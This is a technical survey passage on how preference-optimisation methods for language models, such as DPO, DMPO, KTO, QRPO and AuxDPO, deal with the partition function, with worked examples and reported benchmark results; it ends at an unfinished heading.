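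Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected judgements of this kind. They asked people and ChatGPT which of two responses better answered its own instruction. When one response had won its original comparison and the other had lost, the earlier loser won 19 per cent of the time and another 28 per cent were ties. They paired the instructions at random, so similar prompts might give cleaner results, but the figures suggest that labels for such pairs should be collected rather than assumed.

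Joint preference optimisation (JPO) replaces DPO's probability of the response given the prompt with the joint probability of prompt and response. The paper that introduces JPO proves that the method reduces to DPO when the prompts are identical. The paper does not derive the loss for different prompts from a KL-penalised objective, but such a derivation exists.

Let the policy choose the prompt as well as the response, and penalise its divergence from the reference model's joint distribution. The usual formula now gives

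p∗(x, y) = p_ref(x, y) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_x p_ref(x) · Z(x).

All prompts share one constant, so it cancels in any comparison. If the reference model gives our two prompts equal probability, Z is 1.55, and the best joint policy produces the first prompt with probability 0.5 × 1.9/1.55 = 0.613 and the second with probability 0.387. With β = 1, the log-ratios of the prompts are 0.204 and −0.256, which differ by exactly the missing 0.460. Dividing p∗(x, y) by the prompt's probability under p∗ gives back the original best policy for responses, so letting the joint policy change the prompt probabilities does not change how it responds to a given prompt.

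A joint distribution therefore restores a shared constant if the loss includes the log-probabilities of the prompt tokens, which many DPO implementations leave out, and if the model can adjust them without affecting its responses. The judges must also compare rewards on one scale. Bansal and colleagues doubt that judges could do this for a harmless cooking question and a request for help with stealing a neighbour's wifi.

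JPO won 72.9 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries, against 67.7 per cent for DPO. JPO used both kinds of preference data and so had more training comparisons, but it still won 71.9 per cent when the total was held equal. No experiment removed the prompt probabilities from the loss, so the results do not show whether the restored constant mattered.

### When a user or a tool supplies the next words

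In a dialogue, the agent writes a turn y after a history h, and a user's reply or a tool's output then completes the next history, h′. The agent does not control that part. Its best policy therefore depends on the expected soft value of what follows, and the log-ratio of one turn is

β log( π∗(y|h) / π_ref(y|h) ) = r(h, y) + E[V(h′)] − V(h).

When we add up the turns of a session, the expected value at one step no longer cancels against the value of the history that actually occurred. For a complete session,

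total reward = total log-ratio + V(start) + Σ ( V(h′) − E[V(h′)] ).

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the replies were than the agent could have expected. If two sessions have the same start, V(start) cancels between them, but the difference in luck remains.

The two-token tree gives an example if a tool returns the first token, a or b with equal probability, and the model chooses only the second. The soft values after a and b are 1.099 and 0, with an average of 0.549. The tool's token was therefore lucky by 0.549 in session aa and unlucky by the same amount in ba. The sessions' rewards differ by 1.386, but the log-ratios of the model's own tokens differ by only 0.288. The remaining 1.099 is the difference in luck, and a loss that omits it credits the model with the tool's effect on the reward.

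One might instead score the tool's output as though the model had written it. The arithmetic then works again, because the sum includes the first token's log-ratios of 0.405 and −0.693. But the resulting policy treats the output as its own choice, so it values calling the tool at log(½·3 + ½·1) = 0.693 instead of the average, 0.549, and would take too many gambles. JPO avoids this problem because a prompt comes before any decision.

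If the tool always returns the same output for the same call, as a calculator does, the value of the next state equals its expected value and the ordinary derivation holds. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) covers the general case by keeping the difference between these two values explicit. Its bound on lost reward has one term for errors in the estimated reward and another for this difference, with the expected value taken under an estimated model of the environment. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead defines the value of an action directly from preferences, which splits the overall problem into a separate policy update at each state.

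### One constant for every turn

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty so that only one partition function exists. Their method, DMPO, uses the *occupancy measure* d(h, y), which is the share of all turns, with later turns discounted by γ, in which the agent faces history h and responds with y. Penalising the divergence between occupancy measures gives

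d∗(h, y) = d_ref(h, y) · exp(r(h, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the same for every history. Each turn contributes one β log Z, so sessions of different lengths still leave a remainder. DMPO removes it by dividing each session's discounted sum by the sum of its discount factors. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio of d to d_ref, which leaves a weighted sum of ordinary log-ratios. For turn t of a session with T turns, counting from zero, the weight is γᵗ(1 − γ^(T−t))/(1 − γ^T).

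Because of the division, judges must now be assumed to compare sessions by average reward per turn. With γ close to 1, a session that earns a reward of 1 after five turns scores 0.2, and one that earns the same reward after ten turns scores 0.1.

A more serious problem is that the formula for d∗ assumes the agent can decide how often each history occurs. In the tree, d∗ requires the tool to return a with probability 0.75, but the tool returns it with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. No policy can produce d∗, so the cancellation applies to an unattainable optimum. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable and call their loss a good approximation.

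"Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents" tested DMPO on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. With noisy losing sessions, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. For Llama 2 7B, the average reward on the shopping task was 0.641 with DPO and 0.666 with DMPO. DPO's results got worse as the losing sessions became longer, while DMPO's remained stable. Many of the noisy sessions contained repeated actions or meaningless words, so lower weights on later turns could produce this benefit whether or not the derivation is sound.

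In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) criticise DMPO for applying the discount twice and for dividing by length without proof. They keep the occupancy measure but compare segments with equal numbers of turns, so the same number of β log Z terms appears on both sides. Both segments start from the same history, which ends just before a turn in which the agent made a mistake.

The SDPO loss gives every turn the same weight, which does not follow from the occupancy formula. The occupancy of a turn includes the probabilities of all earlier turns, so summing over three turns counts the first log-ratio three times, the second twice and the third once. Equal weights fit the soft-value derivation better, since it depends on a shared start but not on equal length. That derivation leaves two terms in SDPO: the luck within the segments and, if the segments stop before the session ends, the difference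 in soft value between their last histories.

| Method | Length | Visited histories | Random replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | May differ, if judges compare averages per turn | The agent can choose how often each occurs | Luck remains |
| SDPO | Equal number of turns | As in DMPO, with a shared start | Luck after the start remains |
| *Building Math Agents* | A fixed number of steps | Those that the policies reach | Explicit terms for the gaps in value |

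On SOTOPIA, a benchmark of simulated negotiations and other social tasks, Llama 3.1 8B was paired with a copy of itself and scored 7.95 out of 10 on goal completion after training with DPO, 8.28 with DMPO and 8.56 with SDPO. Each score comes from a single test run, and SDPO used different training sessions from DMPO, so its higher score may come from the data.

### Branching from a shared history

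The most reliable fix is to generate both responses from the same history and apply the loss only to the turn where they differ. Z(h) then cancels as in ordinary DPO, and the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in expected value between the two turns.

The label should also reflect that expected value, but a label based on one continuation of each turn may not. Suppose one turn leads to outcomes worth 1.099 or 0 with equal chance, and the other always leads to 0. The expected difference of 0.549 implies that judges should prefer the first turn 63.4 per cent of the time, but judges who see only one outcome per turn prefer it 62.5 per cent of the time. The error is small here but grows with the spread of outcomes. Averaging several continuations of each turn before comparing the turns reduces the error.

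The main difficulty is generating those continuations. Branching a ten-turn session at every turn and generating five continuations to the end each time takes 275 new agent turns, plus the replies from users and tools. Ma and colleagues reduce this work by asking GPT-4o to find one mistaken turn in each poor session. They generate five new sessions from that point, keep the best, and discard the example if none improves on the original. They still need a simulated partner who can resume a conversation in the middle. An agent that books flights or sends emails would need an environment that can return to an earlier state. Ordinary logs of real conversations aren't enough, because they normally contain only one continuation of each history.

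## Training on single responses, where the partition function stays

Many datasets contain one response per prompt with a score from a program or a reward model, or a user's thumbs-up. There is no second response to subtract, so the partition function stays in the equation for the best policy's log-ratio s:

s(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

A natural way to train on such data is to minimise the squared error

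E[ ( r(x, y) − b(x) − s_θ(x, y) )² ],

where s_θ is the log-ratio of the model in training and b(x), the *baseline*, stands in for β log Z(x).

Leaving the term out means setting b(x) to zero. In the A, B, C example, every target is then 0.642 too high. Meeting all three would make the probabilities add up to 1.9, which no policy can do, so training ends at a compromise. The table gives the result for three baselines when the responses come from the reference model and β = 1.

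| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.344 | 0.329 | 0.327 |
| Mean reward, 0.485 | 0.287 | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| β log Z, 0.642 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |

With a baseline of zero, the worst response is the most likely one. When rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target log-ratio for a wrong answer is zero, so a model that starts from the reference model gets no direct signal to avoid wrong answers.

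The same problem affects thumbs-up labels. If people approve of B with probability σ(0.693), or 67 per cent, the log-ratio alone predicts σ(0.051), or 51 per cent.

Richemond and colleagues point out that a wrong baseline biases training when another policy generated the responses, as with logged data, but not when the current policy has just generated them. In the second case, the baseline's average effect on the update is zero because the policy's probabilities add up to one. With fresh responses at every step, even b = 0 would lead to 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421, although the updates would be noisier.

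### Learning the baseline

Richemond and colleagues train a second network, V(x), to supply the baseline. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises the squared error over the policy and V together. They prove that the only joint optimum is the best policy with V(x) = β log Z(x), provided the data can contain every response the reference model can produce. At zero loss, each response's probability must equal π_ref · exp((r − V)/β), and only one value of V makes these probabilities add up to one.

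With one logged response per prompt, the data do not meet that condition. If C is the only logged response, V = 0 with a probability of 0.8 for C fits perfectly, and so does V = 0.642 with a probability of 0.421. The choice between them depends on what the value network has learned from other prompts.

A second scored response would remove the need for V, since V cancels in pairwise training. The appendix to the DRO paper explains this contrast and also shows what happens if one always uses the best V for the current policy. The loss becomes the variance of r − s_θ across responses to the same prompt, and with two responses this is proportional to

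( [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [s_θ(x, y₁) − s_θ(x, y₂)] )².

This is the loss of REBEL, a pairwise method that uses differences in score instead of recorded choices.

The main drawback of DRO is the extra network. When the policy and V shared one network, the win rate against the initial model fell from 76.6 to 55.5 per cent. *FlowRL* (2025) predicts its learned partition function, Z, from an input that takes less compute, the average of the language model's final-layer representations of the prompt's tokens.

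### KTO's reference point

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) for responses labelled good or bad. The name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With equal weights on the two labels, KTO maximises the average of

σ(s_θ − z) for good responses and σ(z − s_θ) for bad ones,

where z is β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, shared by the whole batch.

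This reference point does not estimate β log Z. For A, B and C, the divergence of the best policy is 0.161, while log Z is 0.642. It does, however, remove log Z in one special case. If z were exact for each prompt and the policy were optimal, then

s(x, y) − z(x) = r(x, y) − (the best policy's expected reward for x).

For C, both sides equal 0.583. Both s and z contain −β log Z(x), so the term cancels in s − z. A response would then count as good if its reward were higher than the policy's average reward.

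A z shared across prompts loses this property. The earlier prompt with responses H and J has a divergence of 0.049, so the average for the two prompts is 0.105. B and J have the same reward, but B scores −0.054 and J scores 0.406. The scores again differ by 0.460, which is the difference between the two prompts' log Z terms.

KTO would not target the KL-penalised optimum even if z were exact. If a share p of users like a response and m = s_θ − z, the average value is pσ(m) + (1 − p)σ(−m). For any p above one half, this keeps rising as m grows, so KTO favours increasing m without limit whether 60 per cent of users like the response or all of them do. Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming a constant Z within a batch, while Matrenok and colleagues describe it as dropping Z and adopting a different objective, for which Z is irrelevant. The second description fits the loss better,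 but the first identifies what goes wrong if one reads KTO's log-ratios as rewards.

With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO won 63.4 per cent of direct comparisons with KTO on UltraFeedback using a model of 770 million parameters, and 57.5 per cent using one of 3 billion. KTO had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers tried three penalty strengths for it and used a default for DRO. But DRO trained on the numerical scores, whereas KTO received only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. We therefore can't tell how much of DRO's lead came from learning V and how much came from having more information.

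### Changing the reward so that Z is known

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating Z by choosing a reward for which it has a formula. Their starting point is that Z depends only on how often the reference model earns each reward. Grouping responses with equal rewards gives

Z(x) = Σ_r P_ref(r|x) · exp(r/β),

where P_ref(r|x) is the probability that a reference response earns reward r. If this distribution is known, nobody needs to list the responses.

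Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) makes the distribution known by replacing each reward with its rank. The new reward q(x, y) is the share of reference responses that score no higher than y. If ties are negligible, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference model: 10 per cent of them fall in the bottom tenth, 20 per cent in the bottom fifth, and so on. The sum becomes an integral,

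Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

This is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is 0.770, so the loss is the average of (q − 0.770 − s_θ)². Starting from the reference model, a response should gain probability only if it ranks in the top 23 per cent. At β = 0.01, it has to be in the top 5 per cent. (The published loss uses 1 + β log β for β log Z, which is accurate at these settings but would give 1 instead of 0.541 at β = 1.)

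The partition function is exact, but for a different objective, which replaces rewards with their ranks and so discards the distances between them. The best policy under this objective is similar to choosing the best of 1/β + 1 reference responses, or 11 at β = 0.1. If the distances matter, one can apply a function f to the rank. Z is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) over t from 0 to 1, which a computer needs to evaluate only once.

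The formula gives the wrong Z when responses tie. A, B and C have ranks of 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so at β = 1 the correct Z is 2.036, not 1.718. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the frequency of each value and computing Z from those frequencies. This corrects Z, but ranking still shrinks the lead of a correct answer over a wrong one. If the reference model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, a wrong answer has a rank of 0.9 and a correct one a rank of 1, so the lead is only 0.1. The lead is smallest on the hardest problems.

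QRPO still has to estimate q by scoring some reference responses to each prompt. This is much easier than estimating log Z because q is a proportion. With ten independent reference responses, the estimate is unbiased and its standard error is at most 0.16 for any β.

The main experiments compare QRPO with three pairwise methods on chat and programming. The researchers trained 225 models per method across the same range of settings, and took all scores and preference labels for the chat tasks from one reward model, ArmoRM. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for models trained on either Magpie-Air or UltraFeedback. The last column gives a Llama model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming problems.

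| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO led clearly with Llama but only matched the best pairwise methods with Mistral. On LeetCode, its lead over DPO was 2.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4. These results show that training on single responses can compete with pairwise training, but QRPO also changes the reward, so the gains may not come from keeping Z.

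The selected QRPO chat models used only one reference response per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the estimated rank is either 0 or 1. More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model, but made little difference when a stronger model had written them.

### Estimating Z from several samples

If the reference model is available, one can estimate the baseline from N of its responses, y₁ to y_N:

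b(x) = β log[ (1/N) Σ_i exp( r(x, y_i)/β ) ].

The average inside the brackets is an unbiased estimate of Z, but its logarithm underestimates log Z on average, which makes the average baseline too low. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate of Z lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it. For A, B and C with β = 1, the average baseline is 0.485 with one sample, 0.555 with two and about 0.62 with eight, compared with the true value of 0.642.

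The bias is much larger when success is rare and β is small. The next table is for a reference model that solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, with N = 8.

| β | True β log Z | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 0.207 |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.466 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.568 |

All eight answers are wrong 43 per cent of the time. The estimate is then exactly zero, the same as leaving Z out.

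In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this estimator in a method called A*-PO. They generate eight reference responses per training problem in advance, then train on one fresh response at a time. They argue that the bias shrinks quickly as N grows, as long as the reference model's chance of success is not close to zero. The algorithm can also discard problems for which every sampled answer is wrong.

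In the experiments, the baseline is estimated with β = 0.5, but the policy is trained with β = 0.001. The larger value makes the estimate less noisy, but it gives a different baseline from the one training requires. For the problem with a 10 per cent success rate, the exact baseline is 0.998 at β = 0.001 and 0.247 at β = 0.5. Using the lower baseline makes the target for a correct answer 0.753. To reach that target at β = 0.001, the policy would have to multiply the answer's probability by e⁷⁵³, which is impossible. The method probably works because the current policy generates each training response, so an error in the baseline has little effect on the average update.

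A comparison with REBEL on the MATH dataset of competition problems tests training on one response per prompt against training on two. Both methods trained Qwen2.5 models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model size | MATH500, REBEL | MATH500, A*-PO | Hours, REBEL | Hours, A*-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 57.8 | 57.8 | 10.33 | 6.92 |
| 3B | 67.0 | 66.2 | 12.88 | 8.78 |
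| 7B | 74.6 | 76.2 | 14.67 | 11.01 |

Accuracy was similar, and the largest gap amounted to eight of the 500 test questions. The clearer benefit was that A*-PO used less memory and took 25 to 33 per cent less time, even counting the time spent estimating the baseline.

The samples can also come from π_θ, the policy being trained. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies exp(R) for each sample by π_ref/π_θ, to correct for sampling from π_θ instead of π_ref, and then averages the results. Here R is the reward on a scale where β = 1. The estimate improves as π_θ approaches the optimal policy. At the optimum, every sample gives Z exactly. For instance, a sample of A gives 1 × 0.5/0.263 = 1.9, and so do samples of B and C.

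More samples don't always improve the trained model. In an experiment in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), using 128 precomputed samples per problem had no clear advantage over using four generated during training. That method multiplies the base model's probabilities by a score that doesn't include the factor exp(r/β), so the result is weak evidence about estimating Z at a small β.

### Replacing log Z with a constant

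The simplest approximation is the mean reward of the reference model's responses. Expanding the logarithm shows how good it is:

β log Z(x) = mean reward + (variance of the reward)/(2β) + smaller terms.

The "smaller terms" are small only if the rewards vary little compared with β, the strength of the penalty. The mean reward is therefore a good approximation only when the penalty is strong.

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a constant of this kind. In each round, the reference model is the current policy, and a response's reward is its chance of beating another response from that policy. These chances average ½ because every win for one response is a loss for the other. SPPO therefore uses ½ as the baseline for every prompt.

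For A, B and C, with win probabilities of 0.39, 0.55 and 0.70 as before, the exact baseline at β = 1 is 0.508, so ½ is an excellent approximation. At β = 0.1 the exact baseline is 0.576, and the difference is enough to reverse the sign of B's target. Using ½ gives B a target of 0.05 and raises its probability, while the exact target is −0.026. At β = 0.01 the exact baseline is 0.684, and the error from using ½ is more than half the range of the rewards.

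Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that the exact solution of training with the mean reward maximises expected reward under the KL penalty plus a chi-squared penalty, whose strength depends on the rewards. This explains the second row of the first table, where the policy has moved towards C but less far than the optimum. The extra penalty restrains the policy most on hard problems. If 10 per cent of answers are correct and β = 0.02, the exact KL solution divides the probability of wrong answers by about 10²¹, while using the mean reward as the baseline divides it by about 150.

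That caution can be useful when the alternative is a bad estimate of log Z. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt, using each batch for 16 updates. Training was stable with the mean reward but highly unstable with a sampled log Z, and could collapse even under a much stronger penalty. Their analysis suggests that the sampled estimate needs at least about 1/p responses, where p is the chance of a correct answer. On the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions, the model averaged between 17.6 and 19.6 per cent with the mean reward, compared with 13.8 per cent with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that also compares each response with others in its group. The study did not include a pairwise baseline.

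Using the same constant for different prompts requires a stronger assumption, because mean rewards can differ between prompts. In the DRO experiments, using one value for the whole batch reduced the win rate against the initial model from 76.6 to 72.1 per cent.

### Choosing by the data

| Data | Option and baseline | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged scores, one response per prompt | DRO: a learned V(x) | V carries over between prompts | A second network |
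| Logged good or bad labels, no room for a second network | KTO: β times the batch's estimated KL divergence | Users judge against a shared reference point | A different objective from the KL-penalised one |
| Fine-grained scores, with a scorer for new responses | QRPO: β log[ β(exp(1/β) − 1) ] | Ranks matter, distances do not, and ties are rare | Scoring reference responses |
| Checkable answers that the reference model often gets right | Sampling: β log of the average exp(r/β) | The samples include enough successes | Several responses per prompt |
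| Rewards that vary little compared with β | Constant: the mean reward, or ½ for SPPO | The variance term is negligible | A more cautious policy when β is small |

DRO can also use good or bad labels, as rewards of 1 and 0, and is the better choice if the aim is the KL-penalised optimum and there is enough compute to train a second network. If answers can be checked but the reference model rarely gets them right, the mean reward is safer than a log Z estimated from samples, especially when the current policy generates the responses. If the dataset contains two scored responses to each prompt, subtracting one from the other, as REBEL does, removes the baseline without any of these assumptions.

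## What an exact cancellation leaves undetermined

Subtracting one response's reward from the other's removes β log Z(x) exactly, but the resulting loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. A policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.04 and 0.02. The first policy leaves 0.4 for all other responses and the second leaves 0.94. The loss also doesn't depend on how either policy divides that remaining probability among the other responses.

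Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state this as a lemma in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so after the probabilities of all the responses that can occur in the data are multiplied by a common factor and the remaining probability is spread over other responses in any way.

Suppose the data compare only B with C. With β = 1, the loss is lowest when C is 4/3 times as likely as B, as it is under the best policy. But a policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0.043 and 0.057 for A, B and C has that ratio too, and it scores −0.265 on the KL-penalised objective, lower than the untrained reference model's 0.485. The KL penalty would rule this policy out because it averages over the policy's own responses, most of which are A. DPO's loss also includes the reference model, but evaluates it only at the responses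 in the dataset.

Which of these equally good minimisers training reaches depends on how the model is parameterised. If every response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise C's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave A's unchanged, because no comparison includes A. The probabilities of A, B and C would end at 0.503, 0.213 and 0.284, so C would gain and A would keep about half the probability. In such a model, training on a single pair always makes the chosen response more likely. A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so the outcome can be very different.

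### When both responses become less likely

Several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses fall during training. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

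Chosen responses can become less likely even when training finds the best policy. If people compare A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy produces C more than 99 per cent of the time, so B becomes less likely even though it wins half its comparisons. At this optimum, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses is −0.317.

Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses, to see where the probability goes. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

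| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called the *hidden embedding*, and has another list for each token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the token's score, then uses a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. To raise No above Never, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No's list minus Never's. The score of any other token whose list points in that direction also rises, possibly more than No's.

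The effect appears even with one number per list. Let Yes be 1, No −1 and Never −1.5, and let the hidden embedding start at 0, so that each token has a probability of one third. No minus Never is 0.5, so training increases the embedding. When it reaches 1, the probabilities are 0.82 for Yes, 0.11 for No and 0.07 for Never. The DPO loss with β = 1 has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, as intended, but the model now usually answers Yes. In a real model, training also changes the token lists, which tends to raise the preferred token's probability, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

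For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score for each training pair. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is the inner product of H_w and H_l minus the squared length of H_w. The derivation simplifies considerably by treating hidden embeddings as free parameters, but the score predicted displacement well. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen responses. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as an indicator, did not predict the falls.

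In their most worrying experiment, they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two answers per prompt, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. The models already refused often, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 2B. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

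### Is the missing partition function to blame?

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes displacement to the cancellation itself, arguing that a loss without Z does not train the model to keep its probabilities calibrated. In its example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second is preferred to the first in the data. DPO lowers the likelihoods of both and leaves the third unchanged, so the total falls below 1. Dividing by the smaller total makes the third response more probable. If the first two fell to 0.2 and 0.25, for instance, the total would be 0.75 and the third response would rise from 0.3 to 0.4.

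A language model's output layer applies a softmax at every token, so the probabilities of all responses always sum to one, as the paper acknowledges. When two responses lose probability, others gain the same total amount in the same step. Adding the model's own partition function to the loss would not help, because it equals 1 for every setting of the parameters and so has zero gradient. The partition function of the true reward is fixed for each prompt, so its gradient is also zero.

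The experiments by Razin and colleagues also count against this explanation. Z cancels in the same way for pairs with high and low CHES scores, yet the chosen responses become less likely in one group and more likely in the other. The paper that gives this explanation is more convincing when it points out that a dataset contains only a few of the possible responses, so the loss lacks information about the others.

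The proposed remedy, N-DPO, adds a penalty for changing the total probability of the pair:

λ · ( log[ ( π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x) ) / ( π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )².

This fills the gap by assuming that the unseen responses should keep their original total probability. The assumption is cautious, but it is not what the KL-penalised objective requires. At β = 1, the best policy raises the total probability of B and C from 0.5 to 0.737, and the penalty works against that increase. Holding the total at 0.5 while matching the ratio would give probabilities of 0.5, 0.214 and 0.286, close to the result with separate scores.

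In practice, N-DPO replaces each response's probability with its average per token (the geometric mean), because the probabilities of whole responses are tiny. This constrains the pair's total probability only loosely. If the average falls from 0.50 to 0.49 for both responses in a pair, each 200 tokens long, the penalty is 0.0004λ, but their actual total probability falls by a factor of 57. N-DPO also divides the log-ratios in the DPO term by length, so Z no longer cancels when the lengths differ.

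The researchers trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change, in points, on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, N-DPO | Benchmarks, DPO | Benchmarks, N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.66 | 25.48 | −2.80 | −0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.72 | 24.97 | −3.25 | +3.04 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.96 | 9.88 | −1.58 | +0.72 |

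N-DPO did better throughout, but its relative gain in win rate for Llama was 15 per cent, not the more than 20 per cent stated in the abstract. To isolate the effect of the penalty, the researchers also set λ to zero and kept the division by length. In that comparison, the penalty accounted for 1.9 points with Mistral, 0.9 with Llama and 0.7 with OLMo. N-DPO's scores there differ from its main results by 1.9 to 4.4 points, so gains of this size are weak evidence. Adding the penalty to SimPO raised the win rate for OLMo from 5.2 to 8.7 per cent but slightly lowered it for the other two models.

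The paper's analysis of single tokens is more informative. With DPO, most tokens in the Llama model had a log-ratio between −2.5 and 2.5 (without the factor β), but the lowest log-ratio in a response was typically around −10. A few tokens therefore caused much of the fall in a response's probability, which may explain why the generated text can improve anyway. N-DPO raised these minimum values for Llama, but its average token log-ratio was lower than DPO's for Mistral (−0.48 against −0.30) and OLMo (−0.38 against −0.16). The N-DPO runs used higher learning rates than the DPO runs for all three models, so the effect of the penalty is hard to judge.

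### A network that cannot represent the answer

More comparisons would determine the probabilities of A, B and C only if the model can represent the best policy. Theorem 1 in the DPO paper does not guarantee that a real network can. Gopalan and colleagues describe the consequences of this limitation geometrically.

A reward function can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair. The log-ratios that a network can produce form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. DPO projects the true reward onto that surface by minimising the sum of the KL divergences between true and predicted preference probabilities, each weighted by its number of comparisons. These counts affect the result only when adding a constant for each prompt cannot bring the true reward onto the surface, as was the case for D, E and F.

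Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model does not have this problem, because the policy does not have to reproduce the reward. When β is large and the policy stays near the reference model, the best change in the parameters is approximately

θ − θ₀ = (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ].

The average is over the reference model's responses, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy. (If F has no inverse, a generalised inverse is used instead.) Two rewards with the same average on the right therefore lead to the same policy, even if they differ on many individual pairs.

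Gopalan and colleagues use this freedom to correct DPO. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to each response's log-ratio, but the δ values must not change that average. For D, E and F, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a small increase in θ raises D's log-probability and lowers E's at the same rate, while F's stays the same, so D and E must have equal δ. Setting βθ = −0.5, with δ = 1.5 for D and E and 0 for F, gives totals of 1, 2 and 0. These are the true rewards minus 1, so every comparison fits exactly and the counts no longer matter. The negative θ also makes E, which has the highest reward, more likely.

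With real data, AuxDPO learns one δ for every response in the dataset and replaces the restriction with a penalty. A model with billions of parameters trained on 60,000 pairs has far more parameters than δ values. Unlike in the small example, only δ = 0 then satisfies the restriction exactly, unless the responses' gradients happen to be linearly dependent. With δ = 0, AuxDPO is the same as DPO, so any benefit has to come from enforcing the restriction loosely, which the theory does not cover. The theory also assumes a large β, while DPO often uses β = 0.1.

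AuxDPO's reported gains are nevertheless large. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4 per cent of MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1 per cent with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0. These results favour AuxDPO but do not show that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores.

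### Unanimous judges and missing comparisons

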